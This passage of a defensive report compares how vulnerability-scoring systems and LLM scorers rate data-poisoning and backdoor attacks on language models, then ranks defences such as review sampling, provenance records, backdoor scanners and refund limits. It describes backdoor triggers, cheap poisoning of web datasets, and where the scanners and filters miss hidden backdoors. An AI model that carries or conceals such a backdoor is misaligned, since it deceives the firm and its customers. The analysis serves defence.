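| Attack | CVSS complexity | CVSS score | DREAD score | OWASP rating | SSVC decision |
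|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojLLM (triggers in prompts) | High | 7.5 (high) | 7.6 (high) | Critical | Immediate |
| Best-of-Venom (preference data) | High | 5.3 (medium) | 6.6 (medium) | High | Immediate |
| CodeBreaker (code completion) | Low | 8.5 (high) | 7.6 (high) | Critical | Immediate |
| Retrieval poisoning (documents an application looks up) | High | 5.9 (medium) | 5.8 (medium) | Critical | Scheduled |
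| Attack on clinical models | High | 5.9 (medium) | 7.2 (high) | Critical | Immediate |
| BackdoorLLM (benchmark) | Low | 9.3 (critical) | 7.8 (high) | Critical | Immediate |
| Composite backdoor | High | 7.5 (high) | 7.0 (high) | Critical | Immediate |
| TA² (changes to internal activations) | High | 7.5 (high) | 7.6 (high) | Critical | Immediate |

The systems disagree most about retrieval poisoning. It is a medium risk under CVSS and DREAD and a critical one under OWASP's methodology, while the SSVC decision is to wait for a scheduled fix. The attack on clinical models is medium, high or critical, depending on the system.

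Attack complexity is high for six of the eight attacks, but three of those six don't work through training data. TrojLLM acts through prompts, retrieval poisoning through documents, and TA² through the model's internal activations. Of the other five attacks, three have high complexity and two have low, which is too few to support a general rating for fine-tuning poisoning.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan were mainly interested in how much each factor varied. A factor that has the same value for every attack can't help a team rank them. For CVSS they measured variation with entropy, which for a factor with two levels is

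entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of attacks at one level. It is 0 if every attack is at the same level and 1 if the attacks split evenly. Six high ratings and two low ones give complexity an entropy of 0.81 in the poisoning group. Privileges required has an entropy of 1.00, scope (whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component) has 0.95, and attack vector has 0.54. The other four factors have 0, because all eight attacks share the same values.

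Attack complexity is high for 27 of the 56 attacks and low for 29. In three of the seven groups, it is the only CVSS factor that varies. For example, the eight evasion attacks, which disguise a model's input to cause an incorrect output, score 7.5 when complexity is low and 5.9 when it is high.

The researchers judge the existing scoring systems inadequate for these attacks because most factors barely vary from one attack to another. SSVC, for example, assigns the decision "immediate" to 47 of the 56 attacks, which gives a team little help in deciding where to start. The researchers conclude that complexity is the most suitable CVSS factor but needs more levels, such as minimal, medium and very high. They also suggest including attack success rates in future systems.

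### Is the fault in the systems or in the scorers?

Low variation doesn't prove that a scoring system is faulty. The attack vector is "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, which may be correct, since people usually reach language models over a network. A factor that doesn't help rank these attacks can still help compare them with attacks on other software.

The language models may have caused some of the uniformity too. Llama and Perplexity each used only two combinations of CVSS values for the eight poisoning attacks, and GPT-4o gave six of the eight the same combination. Human experts who studied the attacks one by one might have found more differences.

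Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed this pattern and sometimes corrected it. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores under OWASP's methodology, they asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed several numbers by one point. Some of the remaining variation therefore comes from their request, which makes the results harder to interpret.

The averages also hide serious disagreement among the three models, which chose different levels of complexity for four of the eight poisoning attacks. For the composite backdoor, Perplexity's values gave a CVSS score of 5.9, GPT-4o's gave 7.7 and Llama's gave 10. The published score, calculated from the averaged values, is 7.5.

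Averaging can even produce a score that none of the models supported. The attack on preference data is the clearest example:

| Scorer | Attack vector | Complexity | Privileges | Harm to secrecy | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Local | High | High | High | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | Local | High | High | High | 5.7 |
| Perplexity AI | Network | High | None | None | 5.9 |
| Average of the values | Local | High | Low | Low | 5.3 |

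None of the three models' ratings included low privileges or low harm to secrecy. Those levels appear only because they lie between the models' ratings, and the resulting score is lower than all three original scores. Complexity was high in all three ratings, so the disagreement in this case came from the other factors.

The study also contains arithmetical errors elsewhere. Four jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, have identical CVSS values, but three score 7.5 and one scores 7.1. Another jailbreak is scored 5.4, but its published values should give 3.7. The CVSS scores for the eight poisoning attacks are all calculated correctly from the averaged values.

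The study therefore doesn't show whether the near-identical scores come from the scoring systems or from the language models that applied them. A better test would have several security experts score the same attacks independently. If they also gave nearly every attack the same values, the likely cause would be the systems or the choice of attacks. If they found clear differences that the language models had missed, the cause would be the models.

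### Language models and 31,000 software flaws

Ordinary software flaws allow a stricter test of automated scoring, because thousands of them already have published scores. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six language models descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and asked them to assign values for the eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics. The researchers removed identification numbers so that the models couldn't look up or remember the published scores.

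The models did well on some metrics, and the best of them matched the published value 89% of the time for user interaction and for attack vector. Their results for attack complexity were much more disappointing. Because 83.85% of the flaws have low complexity, a program that always answered "low" would be right that often.

| Scorer | Agreement with published complexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.66% |
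| Always answering "low" | 83.85% |
| GPT-4o | 81.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.21% |
| Grok 3 | 80.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.29% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.74% |

Only GPT-5 did better than the constant answer, and by less than one percentage point. In a separate test, combining the six models improved on the best single result for complexity by only 0.24 points. The comparison with the constant answer shows that 80% agreement on complexity is unimpressive, although the constant answer itself would be useless in practice because it would miss every difficult attack.

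Newer models than these may well do better, but even a much better one can't recover information that the description leaves out. When Jafarikhah and colleagues asked GPT-4o about some of its mistakes, its answer cited missing details about privileges and configuration, and vague wording that led it to assume low complexity. A model's account of its own errors is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A description of a poisoning attack is likely to have the same gaps if it omits who the attacker is or how the developer checks the data.

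The experiment also makes it more likely that Mansour Bahar and Wazan's models did well on nine known flaws because they had memorized the official scores. When Jafarikhah and colleagues restored the identification numbers for a sample of 1,000 flaws, the results of the models they tested improved greatly because the models reproduced scores from their training data.

People score inconsistently too. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, cited by Jafarikhah and colleagues, 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they scored the same flaws again. Agreement with a published score therefore measures how closely a model matches one assessor's judgement, which may be unreliable.

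### A vendor and a database disagree

*CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software* (NVD, 2026) compares the software company HCL's ratings of flaws in its own products with ratings by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It lists at least 25 flaws that HCL rated high for attack complexity and the database's analysts rated low. For three of these flaws, the two ratings matched on the other seven metrics.

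| Flaw | HCL's complexity and resulting score | Database's complexity and resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-52608 | High, 3.1 (low) | Low, 4.3 (medium) |
| CVE-2025-52609 | High, 3.7 (low) | Low, 5.3 (medium) |
| CVE-2025-52611 | High, 3.1 (low) | Low, 4.3 (medium) |

The scores follow from the CVSS formula and the listed values. In all three cases, the disagreement about complexity is enough to move the flaw into a different severity band.

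As with the Zscaler flaw, the analysts said each time that they had found none of the usual obstacles. HCL could still be right, since a vendor may know about an obstacle that it hasn't described publicly, but a vendor may also have an interest in making its flaws look less serious. The database's analysts seem to rate complexity as low unless they have evidence of an obstacle. This cautious rule gives vendors a reason to explain their ratings.

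Under the same rule, an assessor who knew nothing about the developer's data checks would rate a poisoning attack as low complexity. The rating would then reflect the assessor's lack of information as much as the ease of the attack. The developer knows how it reviews its contractors' work, so it could reasonably reach a different rating. An outsider could tell which rating to believe only if both assessors had published their reasons.

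## How should complexity ratings decide which defences come first?

A complexity rating is more useful as evidence of how likely an attack is than as a ranking of which attacks to deal with first. Dealing with the easiest attacks first is the simplest rule, and it works if the attacks would do similar harm and cost about the same to prevent, but poisoning attacks often differ in both. A firm with a limited budget can instead use the ratings to help estimate risk, then choose defences by how much risk each one removes for its cost.

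### The case for starting with easy attacks

Zahid and colleagues chose DREAD partly because they thought it would help institutions deal with their most urgent risks before attackers could exploit them. A full argument for treating low-complexity attacks first needs five premises:

1. More people can carry out an easy attack than a hard one.
2. The more people can carry out an attack, the more likely it is to happen.
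3. If two attacks would do the same harm, the likelier one is the greater risk.
4. Complexity ratings measure how easy attacks really are.
5. Easy attacks cost no more to prevent than hard ones, and attackers who fail at an easy one mostly give up.

If all five are true, a firm should start with the attacks rated lowest for complexity.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, relies on it. Some large public datasets are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired web address on the list controls the content there. The agencies estimate that effective poisoning by this method costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some, and conclude that even attackers with few resources are a realistic threat. Their examples are web-scale datasets,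 not the smaller sets that firms use for fine-tuning.

The second premise is weaker, because people also need a motive. The third follows from the definition of risk. Most of the disagreement is about the last two.

### Why ease is not enough

The third premise applies only when the attacks cause equal harm, which they seldom do. A refund backdoor could cost the firm far more than poisoning that makes the model overuse exclamation marks.

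Skilled attackers are also the least likely to give up. Someone who hopes to make a large sum from false refunds has good reason to spend months on it. If the firm stops them from poisoning its user votes, they may apply for a job as a contractor. Blocking the easiest route mainly keeps out people with little skill or patience, who may not have been the main danger. Alternatively, the firm could first decide which attackers it wants to stop. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to specify which attackers, including insiders, their security measures are meant to stop.

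Ratings also go out of date. An assessor who believed that success depended on the share of poisoned examples would have rated an attack on a dataset of two million examples as very hard, and would have had to revise that rating after Souly and colleagues' experiments. Each rating should therefore state its date and assumptions, so that the firm knows when to revise it.

The fourth premise fails whenever the scoring systems rate different attacks as easiest, as they do for the firm's three attackers. The fifth leaves out large differences in how much work the defences take. Limiting the votes from each account may take a programmer an afternoon, whereas carefully reviewing 15,000 public examples could take weeks.

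A firm can reasonably defend against the easier of two attacks first if both would do about the same harm and cost about the same to prevent. Otherwise, it needs a method that accounts for those differences.

### Ranking by risk removed for the cost

One such method gives each defence a value:

value = (risk before − risk after) ÷ cost

All the figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a refund backdoor would cost the firm $1 million, and the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1% for the contractor, 0.5% for the outsider and 0.1% for the user. The expected losses are then $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000 a year. The firm is considering four defences.

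| Defence | Yearly cost | Assumed effect | Risk removed each year | Risk removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limits, with human approval above them | $1,600 | Cuts the loss by 80%, whoever attacks | $12,800 | $8.00 |
| Records and review of contractors' work | $1,000 | Cuts the contractor's chance by 60% | $6,000 | $6.00 |
| Checks on the public dataset | $1,000 | Halves the outsider's chance | $2,500 | $2.50 |
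| Limits on votes from each account | $200 | Halves the user's chance | $500 | $2.50 |

Suppose the firm has $1,600 to spend and defends against the attackers in order of their CVSS scores. Under CVSS 4.0, the outsider and the user score 8.2 and the contractor scores 7.1, so the firm would check the public dataset and limit votes. This would cost $1,200 and remove $3,000 of risk, and the remaining $400 wouldn't pay for checking the contractors' work. Under CVSS 3.1, the contractor scores highest, so the firm would check the contractors' work and limit votes. This would also cost $1,200 but remove $6,500 of risk.

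Refund limits would use the whole budget and remove $12,800. A team working from a list of attack scores can easily overlook them because they don't block any route into the data.

The firm has to recalculate the values after adopting each defence. Once refund limits reduce the possible loss to $200,000, the contractor checks remove $1,200 of risk for $1,000, or $1.20 per dollar spent. The other two defences remove only 50 cents per dollar.

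This method's weakness is that nobody has good records from which to estimate the chances. A team that ranks by score avoids estimating them but in effect assumes that harm and cost don't matter. With explicit estimates, the firm can at least change one and see whether the defences end up in a different order.

### What each defence makes harder

| Defence | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
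| Provenance records and contributor limits | Make access harder | Don't stop someone who has a legitimate place among the contributors |
| Filtering and review | Increase the effort | Work only if the filter or reviewer recognises the poison |
| Further clean training | Makes the backdoor less reliable | Has unpredictable effects |
| Backdoor scan | Can find a backdoor before the firm deploys the model | Covers only some kinds of backdoor |
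| Comparison with the original weights | Can reveal tampering with the model file | Is little help against poisoned data |
| Restricted permissions | Reduce the harm from a working backdoor | Don't prevent harm from what the model writes |

Provenance records show where each example came from and who has changed it. The NSA guidance recommends a signed record that people can add to but not delete from. Each person who revises the data should sign the change, and the guidance specifically mentions data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer who downloads a public dataset should check its hash and discard anything that doesn't match. If the stored data later fails its certificate check, the developer should stop the training run and investigate.

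These measures are most useful against an insider, or someone with a stolen login, who alters data after reviewers have approved it. They do less against a contractor who submits a poisoned example, because the signature on it would be genuine. But if the firm finds one bad example, it can use the signature to identify whose other work to check.

### How much should the firm review?

If a reviewer checks examples at random, then

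chance of finding poison = 1 − (1 − poison share)^(number reviewed)

Suppose 100 of the firm's 20,000 examples (0.5%) contain poison. A review of 200 examples would include at least one poisoned example about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995^200). In a dataset of 2,000,000 examples, the same 100 would make up 0.005%, and a review of 200 would include at least one about 1% of the time.

For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 600 examples in the smaller dataset and about 60,000 in the larger one, or 3% of each. At $2 an example, that is $1,200 and $120,000 respectively. If an attacker needs the same 100 examples in both cases, a larger dataset makes the defender's work more expensive without making the attack more expensive.

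These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned example. If the reviewer recognises only one in five, the 63% falls to 18%. The assumed benefit of the contractor checks already allows for missed examples. Reviewing 400 of the contractors' 4,000 examples would cost $800, leaving $200 for record-keeping. If 90 of the 4,000 are poisoned and the reviewer recognises only one in ten, the reviewer has about a 60% chance of catching at least one.

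The 200-example review of the firm's data would find one poisoned example on average, and deleting only that one would leave 99 in place. The firm should instead set aside everything from the same contributor, which it can do only if it has recorded who wrote each example. Review and provenance records are therefore much more useful together than separately.

The firm should also test a model trained on the complete dataset, because some backdoors form only when the poisoned data is mixed with clean data from other sources.

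### Filters and limits on contributors

If a filter stops 90% of poisoned submissions, an attacker who needs 100 accepted examples has to submit about 1,000.

Even if all 400 of the contractor's assignments contained poison, only about 40 would get through. That may still be enough for some backdoors. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of attack that each put 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. A code-completion model then wrote the attacker's insecure code between 35% and 89% of the time, depending on the attack and the type of security flaw.

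The outsider may be able to submit any number of examples, and a language model can write a thousand with little effort, so the filter alone adds little work. If the dataset's maintainers also accept at most 50 submissions from each contributor, access becomes much harder, because the outsider needs 20 accounts that each look genuine.

Rejected submissions are also useful evidence. If the firm suspends contributors after ten rejections, one who submits only poison will first get about one example past the filter, on average. An honest contractor whose work the filter wrongly rejects 1% of the time would have about four rejections in 400 submissions, so the rule would seldom suspend honest people.

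This arithmetic assumes that the filter has the same 90% chance of stopping every poisoned example. A real filter may stop one kind of poison every time and miss another completely. If it misses the attacker's kind, 100 submissions are enough and there are no suspicious rejections. The NSA guidance recommends software that looks for statistically unusual data before training, but it doesn't give a detection rate. Gao and colleagues tested static analysis (checking code without running it), detection by language models, and clustering (grouping similar files), and none was effective against their poisoned code. The 90% is therefore optimistic for carefully disguised poison.

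### Is more clean training a dependable defence?

In the earlier experiments, further training on clean data reduced most ordinary backdoors but didn't always remove them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't dependably clean a model. It also cites targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity. Researchers found that this method improved backdoor removal in the models they tested, even though they didn't use the trigger.

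Some extra training can do harm. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it not to. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that this method made the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* harder to detect. A firm that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor may therefore be unable to tell whether the training removed one or hid it.

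### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a scanner in February 2026 for finding backdoors in a finished model. It doesn't need to know the trigger beforehand, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs. Backdoored models often repeat examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
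2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each piece by how it affects the model. A trigger tends to make the output less varied and quite different from normal, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

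| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that makes the model repeat a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that makes the model write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

The results are promising, but the test was narrow. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and all 47 had one of two behaviours. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The test also included only 13 clean models, too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

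The last step is less general than the others. The researchers used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so finding a refund backdoor would require a test that detects wrongly approved refunds. They expect people could design tests for other behaviours.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it. It also works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs instead of a fixed response. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

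The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on meaning or context. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

But even a partial clue could help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, tested on a model whose trigger was a coded form of the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, and although none of them set off the backdoor, an investigator who saw them would know where to look next.

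Microsoft's scanner would be most useful to the firm on the open-weight model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the scanner's first step would partly recover training data that the firm already has. The firm could instead search its own dataset for recurring phrases and test those, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't try this.

### Tracing a bad output back to the data

CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, starts after a backdoor has worked. Someone reports a piece of insecure code that the model wrote, and CodeTracer looks for the training files responsible. A language model first summarises what makes the code unsafe. A search program then finds the 500 training files closest to the unsafe code, and a language model checks each one for the same flaw.

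In the main tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attack success rate was 3% or lower. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The system also worked with eight million clean files and against two attackers who knew exactly how it operated.

It also flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files. Losing 72 clean files hardly matters to the developer. But most attacks used only 20 poisoned files, so in those attacks more than half of the flagged files were clean. A firm should have a person look at the files before it dismisses a contractor on this evidence.

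Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises another doubt about the low false-alarm rate. The unsafe patterns in the tests are common in ordinary code, so the rate means little unless the clean files contained similar code. The article also notes that two of the three stages rely on GPT-4.1, but this is less serious because Gao and colleagues got consistently strong results with several other models, including Llama-3.1-70B.

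CodeTracer also depends on somebody noticing the bad output and reporting it honestly. An attacker could file false reports to get good data removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest having a person screen the reports. With a refund backdoor, the customer who sees the wrong decision may be the attacker, who has no reason to report it, so the firm would have to find the loss in its accounts.

Gao and colleagues tested only code completion. A similar system might work for refund decisions, but poisoned customer conversations may be harder to tell from genuine ones than insecure code is from secure code. In any case, the firm can trace a bad decision only if it has kept the exact dataset it trained on.

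### Checking the weights and limiting permissions

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing each saved model with the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after every update. This comparison is better at detecting direct edits such as Lazarus, which makes large changes in a few places, than poisoned data, which changes the weights broadly through ordinary fine-tuning. The firm can still use the comparison to check the model it downloads. After its own training, the firm can record a hash of the finished model and use it to check before deployment that nobody has altered the file.

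Microsoft also recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting its outgoing network traffic and having a person approve actions with serious consequences. These measures work no matter how the backdoor got into the model. The firm would apply them by limiting the size of refund the assistant can approve alone and the total amount refunded each day. These limits would not stop a backdoor that makes the assistant give customers false information.

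### What do the law and official guidance require?

The EU AI Act has a binding rule on poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, whose uses could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article does not set a maximum share of poisoned data, specify a scanner or mention complexity ratings.

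Developers don't have to comply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). The firm's refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 may never apply to it.

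The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's security chapter as guidance for frontier developers. According to ASIS International, the code calls for these developers to check training data for signs of tampering and to run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased model weights. A contractor who only writes training examples wouldn't need a background check, but the tampering check would cover their work.

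The American guidance, from the NSA, is advisory too. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance. The guidance recommends that organisations clean their data before every fine-tuning run and handle user feedback as securely as other training data. It also recommends regular risk assessments to decide which actions come first, so, like Article 15, it bases priorities on risk and not on ease of attack alone.

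Some of its advice now looks doubtful. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. They published this in May 2025, before Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly weakens a backdoor. They also suggest that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary changes in the data, but a backdoor may not affect performance until someone uses the trigger.

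### An order for the firm

With the hypothetical costs and chances above, the firm could adopt its defences in this order:

1. Limit the refunds that the assistant can approve, and have a person approve the rest. This reduces the loss whichever attacker succeeds.
2. Record who wrote each commissioned example, and review some of every contractor's work. These checks still save more than they cost once the refund limits are in place.
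3. Compare the downloaded model with the publisher's original, and scan it for backdoors. The comparison is quick and cheap, but it protects only against tampering after publication. The scan may also catch a backdoor that the publisher put there.
4. Keep to one version of the public dataset, verify its hash, and filter and sample its contents.
5. Limit the number of votes from each account.
6. Use further clean training if a test or scan gives a reason for suspicion.

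Once the refund limits are in place, the checks on the public dataset and the limits on votes cost more than they save on refund fraud. The firm might still want them because they also protect against harm that refund limits can't prevent, such as false answers to customers.

A different complexity rating could change this order. If most firms in the industry began using the same public dataset, an assessor could reasonably lower the outsider's attack complexity under CVSS 3.1 from high to low, which would raise the score from 5.9 to 7.5. The change in score doesn't measure how much likelier the attack has become, so the firm has to estimate that itself. If the yearly chance of the outsider's attack rose from 0.5% to more than 1.2%, the checks on the public dataset would be worth more per dollar than the contractor checks and move up to second place. The limits on votes would overtake the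 contractor checks if the yearly chance of the user's attack rose from 0.1% to more than 0.24%.

Refund limits are harder to move from first place. The contractor checks would overtake them only if the contractor's chance rose from 1% to more than 3%, with the other chances unchanged.

If AI tools made all three attacks easier and raised their chances by the same factor, the order of these four defences wouldn't change, because their values would rise in proportion. But more of them would be worth paying for. If the chances doubled, the dataset checks and the limits on votes would break even on refund fraud alone.
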